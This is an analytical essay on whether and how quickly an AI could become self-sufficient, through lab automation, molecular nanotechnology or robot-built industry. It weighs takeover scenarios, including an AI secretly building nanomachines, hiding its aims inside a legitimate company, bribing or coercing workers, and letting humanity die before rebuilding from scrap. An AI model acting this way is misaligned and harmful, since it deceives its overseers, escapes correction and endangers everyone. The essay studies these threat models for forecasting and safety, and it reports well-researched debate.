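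A laboratory can test all 26 designs at the same time, so a low success rate uses more money and materials but adds very little time. Going from 11% to 27% saves 16 tests but no rounds, because one round was already enough. The larger saving in tests came earlier. Shanehsazzadeh notes that early campaigns screened 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find any that bound, while recent methods find them among tens or hundreds. By July 2025 the company Latent Labs was testing as few as 30 to 100 designs per target (*Latent-X*, 2025). Most of this improvement came from specialised models, which had learned from the same kind of measurements as AlphaFold, before general-purpose AI took over the planning.

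The formula is also too optimistic, because failures are not independent. None of Claude's 30 designs for one target, MBP, bound. If each design had an independent 27% chance of binding, all 30 would fail about once in 12,600 attempts. The models or their tools probably made an error about the target that affected every design, so ordering more of the same would not have helped. Another protein clumped during testing, which made all 120 measurements useless at both laboratories. Better designs would not have prevented this, so someone would have had to change the test and run it again.

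Binding is also only the start. As oaoage points out, a useful protein must also bind to the right thing and nothing else, stay stable, have the intended biological effect and be safe. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of passing each of those four tests. Then the chance that it binds and passes them all is

0.109 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.7%,

and a laboratory would need about 440 designs for a 95% chance of one complete success. It could in principle run every test on all 440 at once, but nobody wants to pay for 440 animal studies. In practice a company tests binding first and takes only the survivors further, so the project has at least five stages in a row, each with its own wait, even if nothing has to be repeated.

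Combining parts makes design harder still. Suppose a machine needs ten new proteins, each of which must stick to its neighbour and has a 10.9% chance of working. If a designer makes one version of each and can test only the finished machine, the chance that all ten work is 0.109¹⁰, or about one in four billion. If the designer makes 50 versions of each and can test them separately, the chance of finding a working version of all ten is about 97%. Whether an AI needs one round of experiments or thousands may therefore depend on whether it can test parts separately, which matters a great deal for nanotechnology.

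### Laboratories that run themselves

Several companies are now trying to automate laboratory work. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two laboratories that tested Claude's designs, describes a loop in which a general-purpose AI plans a project, specialised models design the molecules, an automated laboratory tests them and the AI learns from the results. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the company built such a laboratory with Ginkgo Bioworks and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. OpenAI calls repeated experimentation the bottleneck in much of life science.

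A lower cost does not show that the AI needed fewer experiments than people would have. To measure that, researchers would have to give an AI and human experts the same goal in similar laboratories and count the tests each used, much as *TasteVal* did for AI research on a computer chip. LabBench gives no such count because nobody ran the experiments that the AI agents chose.

Adaptyv Bio held an open competition to design proteins that bind to a target called RBX1, and 9 of the 245 new designs bound. Claude later designed proteins for the same target, and 28 of 90 bound. The competitors needed about 27 tests per success, while Claude needed about three. However, Claude had newer tools and reports from earlier competitions to learn from, so it needed fewer tests partly because of experiments that other people had already done.

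The other comparison involves a protein that helps turn adult cells into stem cells. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences redesigned it using a model trained mainly on biological data. More than 30% of the model's suggestions outperformed the natural protein in the laboratory, whereas an earlier team had tested a few thousand variants to find a handful of improvements. OpenAI also warned that computer-only tests of such models often have limited value, because better scores may not mean better real-world results.

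These reductions in the number of tests are large, but they may not shorten the wait by as much, because a laboratory could have run many of the tests in parallel. An automated laboratory can shorten each round of tests. An AI that needs 50 one-day rounds finishes in 50 days, while a better reasoner that needs only three rounds, but spends three weeks on each because it has to wait for deliveries, takes 63. The effects of better reasoning and faster equipment multiply, so a tenth as many rounds, each taking a tenth as long, would cut the wait to a hundredth.

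This works for binding tests, where the binding itself takes minutes and most of the delay comes from making proteins and moving samples. It would not work for a study of how a treatment affects mice after three months. Even an AI that guessed the right treatment on its first try would have to wait for the result or act without knowing whether it was right.

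## Could an AI invent molecular nanotechnology without years of laboratory work?

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing in which molecule-sized machines put atoms or small groups of atoms exactly where a design calls for them. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler formally proposed it in 1986, according to Future Timeline (2026). The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of supporters, credits his 1992 textbook *Nanosystems* with making the basic scientific case that it could work. Drexler imagined factories with tiny gears, belts and arms that could build a huge range of products, including more factories.

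Once the technology existed, it would be fast because the machines could copy themselves. Suppose the first machine weighed about as much as a bacterium, a trillionth of a gram, and every machine copied itself once an hour. A kilogram is 10^15 times heavier, and log₂(10^15) is about 50, so 50 doublings would produce a kilogram of machines in roughly two days. If copying took a day, it would take 50 days. Nearly all of the delay therefore comes before the first copy. Chris Phoenix, who designed a nanofactory on paper, thought the same. In Foresight Institute's *Nanofactory design study prompts concern*, he says that ordinary engineering could handle everything except the fabricator, the mechanism that does the chemistry, which would need significant research.

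### Yudkowsky's lower bound

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable mind with a modest channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, could easily gain overwhelming power and stop depending on human infrastructure. He illustrates this with a story about nanotechnology, in which an AI orders proteins by email and has them mixed in a beaker. He chose nanotechnology because people had already analysed in some detail what such machines should at least be able to do. He calls the story a lower bound because a superintelligence might know a better method.

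This protects his argument from some objections, because showing that one design would jam does not show that every design would. But the analyses he relies on describe what a finished machine could do, and give little evidence of how many experiments it would take to build one. Forecasts of when nanotechnology would arrive have been poor. In 1999, Yudkowsky himself guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

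### What people have built atom by atom

In 2023 titotal, the physicist who criticised the falling-apple argument, reviewed the experiments with help from Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had attempted some of them.

Two theorists, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, helped start the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They hoped to have many machines assembling complex structures at once by 2023 and commercial nanofactories by 2030. They planned to build with very stiff materials such as diamond. As far as titotal could tell, everything on the project's publication list was theory or simulation. When critics raised practical problems, in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (2008) Freitas and Merkle called several of them "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers."

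One of the group's papers shows how hard a single step can be. A tool had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is too small to grip the atoms, so it has to bond with them chemically and then break that bond without pulling them off the surface. In the simulations, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. In a later simulation it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

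Moriarty's team, the only experimental one in the project, spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images. Its microscope scanned the surface with a very sharp tip, and whenever the tip lost its shape, someone had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. The team switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with. As titotal points out, a theorist could easily have missed this problem, and it made years of calculations about diamond useless for the time being.

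Researchers have moved atoms and molecules on surfaces since about 1990, when IBM scientists used a scanning probe microscope to spell out the company's initials in xenon atoms. Moriarty said that nobody had since used such a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure. In 2023 titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

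Part of this record is now out of date. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that works with Freitas and Merkle, has reversed the microscope's usual arrangement. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025), Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues put the building site on a flat silicon probe and scattered upright molecules on the surface below it. Each molecule serves as both the microscope's tip and a tool that can add or remove atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used this method to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), Blue, Morin and colleagues used it to remove silicon atoms.

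| Operation | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

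The four carbon steps in the table, done in order, make a structure of eight atoms. If the steps are independent, the chance that all four succeed is

0.93 × 0.97 × 0.92 × 0.84 ≈ 70%.

If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps will finish without a failure about once in 1,400 attempts. Building a machine with millions of atoms would therefore require far better reliability or a way to fix mistakes. Blue and colleagues made a little progress on fixing mistakes when they noticed a stray silicon atom and removed it.

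The method is also slow. In the hydrogen experiment, Barrera and colleagues took an image, moved the surfaces slightly closer, pulled them apart and took another image. They repeated this, bringing the surfaces a little closer each time, until something changed. They worked in a vacuum at about −269 °C, after hours of preparing the silicon. Even if someone could place two atoms every minute, around the clock and without a mistake, a machine of a million atoms would take 347 days to build.

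These results weaken some of the older objections. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that molecular tools would be too bulky to control individual reactions and too sticky to release what they carried. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay by cryonics supporters at Biostasis, argues that the experiments largely vindicate Drexler on this point. Cryonics supporters hope that molecular machines will one day repair frozen bodies, but their claim seems fair for the handful of reactions in the table. The essay also lists what nobody has yet shown, including reloadable tools, many tools working at once, useful three-dimensional products and replication by an independent laboratory. The largest carbon pattern so far is a flat X of 18 atoms, and the longest carbon chain has four.

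The results also make titotal's estimate of 60 years look less secure. It assumed the current rate of research, and titotal had found hardly any publications on the subject after 2013, whereas the paper by Cowie and colleagues has 47 authors. Almost nobody was doing the experiments for much of the time since 1986, so the time elapsed is weak evidence of how long the experiments take.

Other methods are improving too. An international team has used electron beams to move columns of atoms inside a solid crystal, according to Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* (2026).

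### Could an AI simulate the experiments instead?

Molecular simulations can be inaccurate as well as slow. The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company said in an online debate that simulations of the relevant reactions take days or weeks and still often disagree with laboratory results. The error can be larger than the energy difference that determines the outcome of the reaction.

In the Canadian work, for example, the carbon stays on the surface only if its bond to the tool breaks first as the tool pulls away. A simplified calculation by Cowie and colleagues put the strength of that bond at 5.200 electronvolts (a unit of energy) and the bond to the surface at 5.139. This difference of about 1% slightly favours the carbon leaving with the tool, but in the laboratory it usually stayed on the surface. A more detailed simulation of the whole movement predicted the correct result.

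But theory also helped. Blue and colleagues had a tool that sometimes left carbon behind and sometimes removed a silicon atom. They reasoned that replacing one germanium atom in the tool with carbon would strengthen its hold and favour removing silicon. After they made that change and shortened the tool's legs, it removed a silicon atom in every trial. A better reasoner might make many such improvements with few experiments, but it would still need some way to find out which of its calculations to trust.

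The company founder points out that there is no archive of data on the reactions needed for molecular nanotechnology comparable to the protein archive used to train AlphaFold. An AI could train a fast approximate model, but many different models might fit the few published results equally well and predict different outcomes for the next reaction.

### Would the first machine work?

Another critic of Yudkowsky, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that an AI might eventually build nanomachines but denies that it could do so in one attempt. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every component. Nobody has done this for nanomachines, so the AI would need good laboratories to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. The critic also doubts that it could disguise this work, because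 most of what it needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of protein folding, which in 2008 he had considered the hardest step in his scenario. He had expected an AI to manage it only for proteins chosen because they fold predictably, and AlphaFold did much better than that. AlphaFold relied on past measurements, so it is a weaker precedent for nanotechnology, but a designer can still choose easy cases, since it only has to predict a few molecules that are enough to build with. Another commenter added that the AI would need computationally intensive simulations only for the basic parts of its design, just as chip designers simulate a single transistor in detail and then use a much simpler model of it in the full circuit.

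Yudkowsky's route also starts with proteins, not a microscope, so Moriarty's trouble with diamond doesn't refute it. titotal doubts that starting with proteins would help much, because a floppy biological machine would have to hold its tools steadier than a computer-controlled microscope can. Current protein results are not encouraging for success on a single attempt either, since most of the designs in Anthropic's test did not even bind to their targets.

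A commenter in the online debate proposed a thought experiment in which 10,000 of the smartest human engineers and scientists, immortal and with perfect memories, think about nanotechnology for a billion years. They can use 10^30 computer operations for simulations but can run essentially no useful experiments. The commenter thought they would have about a 40% chance of success, and that a superintelligence might be more capable still.

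The company founder said they would certainly fail. He compared the task to guessing how many fingers he was holding up behind his back, which nobody could work out in a billion years of thought. The two mainly disagree about whether existing data already determine which designs would work. If they do, enough thinking could find one, but if the data fit many possibilities that behave differently, someone has to make new observations. Neither showed which is true. The 40% came from a general intuition that anything physically possible has a reasonable chance of being achievable with enough intelligence.

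Even if 40% is right, we can infer little from it about speed. The engineers would do 10,000 × 10^9 = 10^13 person-years of thinking. To match that in one year, the 300 million AI copies in Karnofsky's calculation would each have to think about 33,000 times as fast as a person. A superintelligence might need much less thinking if its ideas were better, but nobody knows how much less.

Biology gives a stronger reason to think self-copying machines are possible, since every bacterium is one. Bacteria can also run on cheap materials and work at room temperature. An AI might therefore modify living cells instead of inventing something new. The critic on the Alignment Forum replies that the AI would then have to make the cells communicate, carry out complicated instructions and connect to its computers, which would also be a large research project.

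### How to estimate the time

Most of the numbers in this dispute are guesses. A more careful estimate could follow the method proposed by Denain and Ho of Epoch AI, which is to choose one technology and one set of assumptions about the AI, then estimate how long it would take. They build on exploratory engineering, the practice of working out plausible designs for things nobody can yet make. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successful examples, and both examples also show that a correct calculation can come decades before the machine.

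To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Denain and Ho suggest starting with a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If those AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. But if they failed, a superintelligence might still succeed.

For nanotechnology, the target might be a machine that copies itself from simple chemicals with no human handling. An estimate could start from the stages in Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap*, a full research proposal that they began in 2008 and released in 2025. Suppose a million expert-level AIs think a hundred times faster than people and direct human technicians at 100 microscopes like CBN's. Thinking would take little time, so the total would be close to E, the waiting time.

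| Input | What people know | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | A few work on silicon | How many different ones a machine needs |
| Reliability | 84% to 100% per step in the Canadian tests | How well automatic correction would work |
| Speed | One site at a time, with images between steps | How many tools could work at once |
| Design | Living cells copy themselves | Whether any non-biological design works |
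| Rounds of research | Redesigning one tool fixed one problem | How many redesigns must follow one another |

Suppose the project has five stages, each with ten rounds that must run in order, and each round takes a week because chemists have to make and test a new tool. The project would take 50 weeks. With a hundred rounds per stage, it would take nearly ten years. With ten rounds per stage and automation that cut each round to a day, it would take 50 days. None of these figures comes from a measurement, and the total times span most of the range that people argue about. The number of rounds matters most and is the hardest to estimate. The 100 microscopes would help only with tests that could run in parallel.

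### Possible, eventual, or quick and unseen

People often treat at least three claims about nanotechnology as one, though the evidence for them differs greatly.

There is good evidence that some form of molecular nanotechnology is possible. In a discussion of the 2023 review, titotal gave a probability above 95% that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria could exist. A more optimistic commenter gave a similar figure for a general-purpose nanofactory made of any material. The commenter gave diamond-like machines an 80% chance, while titotal gave them at most 10%. The Canadian experiments have since made precise chemistry with molecular tools more credible, but they involved building on silicon, and nobody has made a moving part.

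If molecular nanotechnology is possible, an AI with enough time, laboratories and computing power would probably invent it eventually. Both of them accepted this for the extreme case of a galaxy full of superintelligences working for a million years. For an AI on Earth, success depends on staying in operation and keeping access to laboratories for as long as the work takes.

The claim that an AI would do this quickly and without anyone noticing has the weakest evidence. The optimistic commenter guessed that a million superintelligences had about a 50% chance of succeeding within a few years, but imagined them running an obedient country, not working in secret. As titotal points out, an AI that hires people has to work at their pace, and to do without them it would first need people to build an automated laboratory.

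Secrecy might matter less if the research looked legitimate. CBN is openly trying to manufacture things atom by atom, with money from the Canadian government. An AI working for such a company could run the experiments in full view and hide only what it meant to do with the results. But it would have to wait for the company to provide equipment and money, and the staff would know how close the project was to a working machine.

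Yudkowsky's story, in which everyone dies at the same moment with no warning, requires molecular nanotechnology to be developed quickly and without anyone noticing. Most other arguments about AI takeover don't require this, because an AI might gain control with existing weapons, computers and human helpers. The commenter who proposed the billion-year thought experiment thinks the nanotechnology dispute is mostly unimportant because they expect weaker AIs to make humans obsolete before any AI is powerful enough to settle it.

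The critic on the Alignment Forum argues that if an AI needs years of help from leading laboratories before it can replace people, researchers could use those years to study and correct it. But the critic concedes that an AI could take control of human institutions without nanotechnology. In that case, the AI would still depend on human workers during the laboratory work, but people might already have lost the power to correct it.

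## When could AI do without human workers, and how fast could it build replacements?

Without molecular nanotechnology, an AI could outlive humanity only if ordinary machines replaced human workers. No AI could arrange that today. If everyone died tonight, power stations would run out of fuel or shut down automatically with nobody to restart them, and most data centres' backup generators would use up their fuel within days. Chips that still had electricity would gradually fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days, or roughly one fault a year for every 12 chips. Many faults don't ruin a chip, but someone has to deal with them, and only a few factories can make replacements.

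*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* points out that an AI needs replacement machines only if it intends to survive in a world without people. Cotra calls an AI population, including the chips, power plants, factories and robots it relies on, self-sufficient if it can keep making copies of itself indefinitely without people. At first it might fit more copies onto the same chips by improving its own code. After using up those gains, it would have to mine pure quartz, turn the quartz into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations.

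Self-sufficiency therefore depends on both the AI's capabilities and what people have installed. An AI with the skills to run a power station would still lose power if people had never given it the robots to do so. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would keep AI companies and their suppliers from installing such automation for more than a couple of years once the technology worked, because they already automate whatever they can.

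### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Machines will probably make people unnecessary gradually. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines three points in this process by asking what would happen to an industry if its human workers vanished. Y(H, M) is the industry's output with both people (H) and AI-run machines (M), and a zero replaces whichever is missing.

- Adequacy is the first point at which Y(0, M) is greater than zero, so the machines can produce something by themselves.
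- Parity is the first point at which Y(0, M) is greater than Y(H, 0), so losing the people would do less damage than losing the machines.
- Supremacy is the first point at which Y(0, M) is greater than Y(H, M), so output would rise if the people left.

The table shows invented figures for an industry that produces 100 units with both.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI-run machines |
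|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 10 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 10 |
| Parity | 11 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 101 | 10 |

Farming is still in the top row. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery and by 100% without people, because tractors would sit idle. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, since a human partner only slows them down.

Cotra applies these terms to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and would not be very surprised if it had already happened. Parity might follow about two years later, and supremacy within another year. After that, she thinks automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

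An AI that could produce everything it needed would still not be fully self-sufficient unless its factories could replace hardware as fast as it wore out. Suppose chips last ten years and the factories, without people, can replace only 1% of the original stock each year. The AI population would shrink to about a tenth of its original size and level off there, even if every other part of the system kept working.

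### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. They debated the question in the magazine Asterisk (*How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

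Lee bases his forecast on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee knows of no major breakthrough they needed to spread. He suspects repairs, human support and thin profits held them back.

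He thinks humanoid robots lack the sensitivity and precision of human hands and the durability of human bodies. A person can work for decades, while a prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Once a robot has all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

Cotra suspects that poor AI, rather than poor hardware, keeps today's humanoid robots from being very useful. If so, better AI would make existing designs useful. Manufacturers are already increasing production. She asked Lee whether he would extrapolate a trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He said that manufacturing volume and cost do follow predictable curves, but that it is harder to predict when robots will become reliable. So the two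 disagree more about whether the trend has started than about how fast factories can expand, and on Lee's view most of his 50 years would pass before it starts.

They also disagree about knowledge that exists only in workers' heads. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those skills, because a chip shortage makes the skills valuable, and that a capable enough AI could learn the rest by reading and trial and error. Her answer is stronger for chip factories than for obscure suppliers, because nobody has the same incentive to record the suppliers' work. She expects general-purpose robots to do that work.

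Starship's history is weaker evidence about an AI that didn't care about profit, because such an AI could keep running robots that lost money. But during the build-up it would depend on companies that do care about profit, and they would not make a hundred million robots that nobody wanted to buy.

Cotra also asked how many people an AI would need if it could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee accepted that an AI might be able to run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people because the work is so spread out. If a machine needs a mineral from Chile, for example, someone has to be at the mine there. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems also takes tens of millions of people, though neither of them has counted. The number matters because an AI might be able to secretly bribe or coerce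 a thousand workers, but it could not do so with ten million.

### Could two robots start again from scrap?

Steven Byrnes thinks the AI might need very little to start. In the online debate about engineered pandemics, he argued that an AI could let the power grid fail and rebuild afterwards. To isolate the disagreement, he asked his opponent to suppose that everyone had died and one AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann was left, running on a single chip with a solar panel and two remotely operated robots. Each chip and panel the robots scavenged would support another copy of the AI, and the robots could build more robots from scrap.

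The scenario depends first on how much computing power the AI needs. Byrnes expects future systems to need about one chip for each human-equivalent mind. His opponent expected the first AI that could transform the world to need much more. If a mind required a whole data centre, two robots and a rooftop panel could not keep it running.

They disagreed mainly about electricity. The opponent argued that the grid would collapse within days, leaving the AI without power. Byrnes replied that he had included solar panels for this reason. Many home systems shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could fix that with car batteries and common parts. The opponent then accepted that an AI independent of the grid could rebuild, though painfully and slowly. He had earlier expected an AI that had not first automated the economy to need at least 300 to 3,000 years, because it would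 have few easily reached resources and very little computing power.

Byrnes also relies on the equipment lasting. He estimates that solar panels would last 30 years and says graphics chips reportedly last for decades. The AI could keep its chips cool and clean, and could take hundreds of millions more from abandoned data centres. Meta's failure figures suggest shorter chip lifetimes, but Meta was running its chips hard.

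The robots are the weakest part of the argument. Byrnes points out that students have built $20,000 machines that can vacuum and cook a meal under remote control, and that engineers can make good mechanical hands from common parts. Nobody has shown that such machines could build a working copy of themselves from scrap. They would also have to make new chips before the old ones ran out. Byrnes thinks they could draw circuits with electron beams, a much simpler method than today's factories use. This method is very slow, so the AI might need square kilometres of machines, but it would not have to compete with anyone.

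The fewer robots the AI had at the start, the faster they would have to build more. If it needed ten million robots to run mines, factories and power supplies, and its solar panels would fail in 30 years, it would have to reach ten million within that time.

| Robots at the start | Doublings needed | Longest time each doubling can take |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3 | 16 months |
| 1,000 | 13.3 | 27 months |
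| 50,000 | 7.6 | 47 months |

If a simpler industry needed only 100,000 robots, the original two could take 23 months for each doubling. Spare panels and chips would also extend the deadline. On these figures, a recovery from two robots looks difficult but not absurd, and it would be much easier for an AI that waited until people had built many more robots.

Byrnes's thought experiment also leaves no survivors. A real pandemic would probably leave some, and they might smash the panels. But an AI that wrongly believed it could rebuild, or did not care whether it survived, might kill everyone anyway.

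### An industrial explosion

An AI with many robots could use them to build factories that make more robots. Forethought calls the resulting runaway growth an industrial explosion and expects it to have three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them, watching through cameras and advising each worker. Forethought guesses that workers would become about twice as productive and their organisations about three times as productive. Office workers moving to manual jobs might also double the manual workforce. Together, these changes would give a one-off increase in output of roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers and can build more robots without them. Networks of factories would do this together, with some machines making parts for others, rather than each robot copying itself. In the final stage, molecular nanotechnology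 takes over because very small machines can copy themselves faster.

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time in two ways. The first uses 2022 data on American manufacturers, which had about $2.08 worth of buildings and equipment for every dollar of value they added that year. At that rate, producing value equal to their buildings and equipment would take about two years, and better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The second method calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself, which would be five months if it cost $100,000 and did work worth $240,000 a year. But doubling the robot population in five months would require new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive if it was possible at all. Forethought's main text gives an estimate of about a year per doubling and its appendix gives "a few years", compared with six years for the most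 recent doubling of the world's robots.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure from more detailed data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used American government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He modeled replacing human workers with robots and chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could grow without any industry running short of supplies.

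A simple case shows the principle. Suppose equipment worth $100 makes $70 worth of new equipment a year, after covering materials, energy and wear. If all the new equipment goes straight to work, the doubling time is

ln 2 / 0.7 ≈ 1 year.

Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of its output and extra factories are of little use without extra workers. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months.

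Growth would be slower at first because hardly any of the necessary robots exist. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double and electricity generation to take about four. Robot production could still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

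Binder's estimate is cautious in one way, because it assumes no new technology. But it also assumes an AI that can do any remote job and robots that can do physical jobs, and those assumptions cover most of what Cotra and Lee disagree about. A forum user who shared Moorhouse (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence that it was likely.

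### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Cotra used 10,000 humanoid robots a year as a rough figure for current production. Going from there to 100 million a year, slightly more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes, takes

log₂(100,000,000 / 10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings.

At one doubling a year, that takes about 13 years, which is within Lee's range of 10 to 20. At four doublings a year, it takes 3.3 years.

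The starting figure is already out of date. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Other counts for the same six months differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports counts of 19,100, more than 22,000, and over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000 (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). The Chinese company Unitree had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total by August (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026).

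The disagreement matters less because the highest count is only about one doubling above the lowest. On IDC's figures, the industry is making about 50,000 robots a year, and that output would have to double 11 times to reach 100 million. A rise of 432% in a year is about 2.4 doublings.

Growth might also accelerate as manufacturers gained experience. Based on records of other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling in the number of robots takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every m such doublings, then after k doublings the next one takes 2^(−k/m) years.

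| Pace of growth | Years from 10,000 a year to 100 million | Years from 50,000 a year to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| One doubling a year | 13.3 | 11.0 |
| One at first, accelerating slowly (m = 5) | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| One at first, accelerating moderately (m = 3) | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| One at first, accelerating quickly (m = 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.4 doublings a year, as in early 2026 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Four doublings a year | 3.3 | 2.7 |

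Changing the starting point fivefold makes little difference in most rows, while modest differences in the pace change the answer by years. The recent pace may not last, because young industries often grow quickly and then slow down, and in 2026 manufacturers were still testing many of their robots on trial factory lines. So far, though, forecasters have underestimated this industry. In mid-2026 Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Lee told Cotra that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Production has risen rapidly, but he also wanted to see cheaper, more repairable robots.

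Reliability is harder to measure, because manufacturers announce shipments but rarely publish how long their robots work between breakdowns. Its effect on growth can be large. Suppose building a robot takes b years of robot labour, including its share of the parts and factories, and each robot lasts L years on average. The population then grows at a yearly rate of

1/b − 1/L.

When b is one year, the number of robots doubles in about nine months if each robot lasts ten years, and in nearly 17 months if each lasts two. If each lasts only one year, the number never grows, because every new robot replaces a broken one.

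*The jagged frontier gets a body* (Candelon and Asséo, 2026) describes how uneven robots' abilities still are. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, and then crashed into a barrier because it could not stop. Candelon and Asséo estimate that robots already clean and inspect at scale, will handle parts on assembly lines within three years, and will give general help at home in 10 to 15 years. Both are investors, and Asséo helps to sell AgiBot's robots in Europe, so they have an incentive to be optimistic. A self-sufficient AI would not need robots to do housework, but repairing a storm-damaged substation may be more like housework than assembly-line work.

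### How fast could the power supply grow?

Robots and chips need electricity, and solar panels take energy to make. If a power system needs P days (its payback time) to generate as much energy as went into building it, it cannot double in less than P × ln 2 days, even if nothing else limits its growth. Binder finds that, with current methods, an industry powered by solar panels would have a payback time of about 1.6 years, so its power supply could not double in less than about 13 months.

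In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, which Epoch AI cited as the only public study of its kind, Binder asks how much better a new solar design could do. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. An economy that doubled every few months could use thin panels that lasted only a year, since it would soon have many more panels. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, Binder's system generates as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. After he adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time that materials spend in them, the shortest doubling time is 16 days. Across several designs, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month, even with a 12-day delay at every link in the supply chain.

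These are lower limits on the doubling time, not forecasts. The design needs abundant robot labour and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder also thinks robots, vehicles and chips might limit growth more than energy does, because their supply chains are longer. He could not work out their limits in the same way.

Binder's result rules out some faster estimates for a solar-powered economy. Forethought calculated doubling times of a few hours, or under a second in the most extreme case, by extending its experience curves until the Earth was full of robots. It preferred days or weeks as the limit, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks, though that comparison leaves out the need to build a power grid. A commenter on the analysis objected that solar panels could not generate the energy used to make them fast enough for the shortest of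 Forethought's doubling times, and Binder's figures support the objection.

### The factories in AI 2027

The million robots a month in AI 2027 would be 12 million a year, about 240 times the rate in early 2026, or 7.9 doublings. If output keeps doubling at its current pace, manufacturers would get there around the middle of 2029, roughly half a year after the scenario's date. But that pace would have to continue while the industry becomes hundreds of times larger. In the Second World War, American factories raised their output of military aircraft from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year, but growth slowed. Output more than tripled in 1941 and rose only about 12% in 1944.

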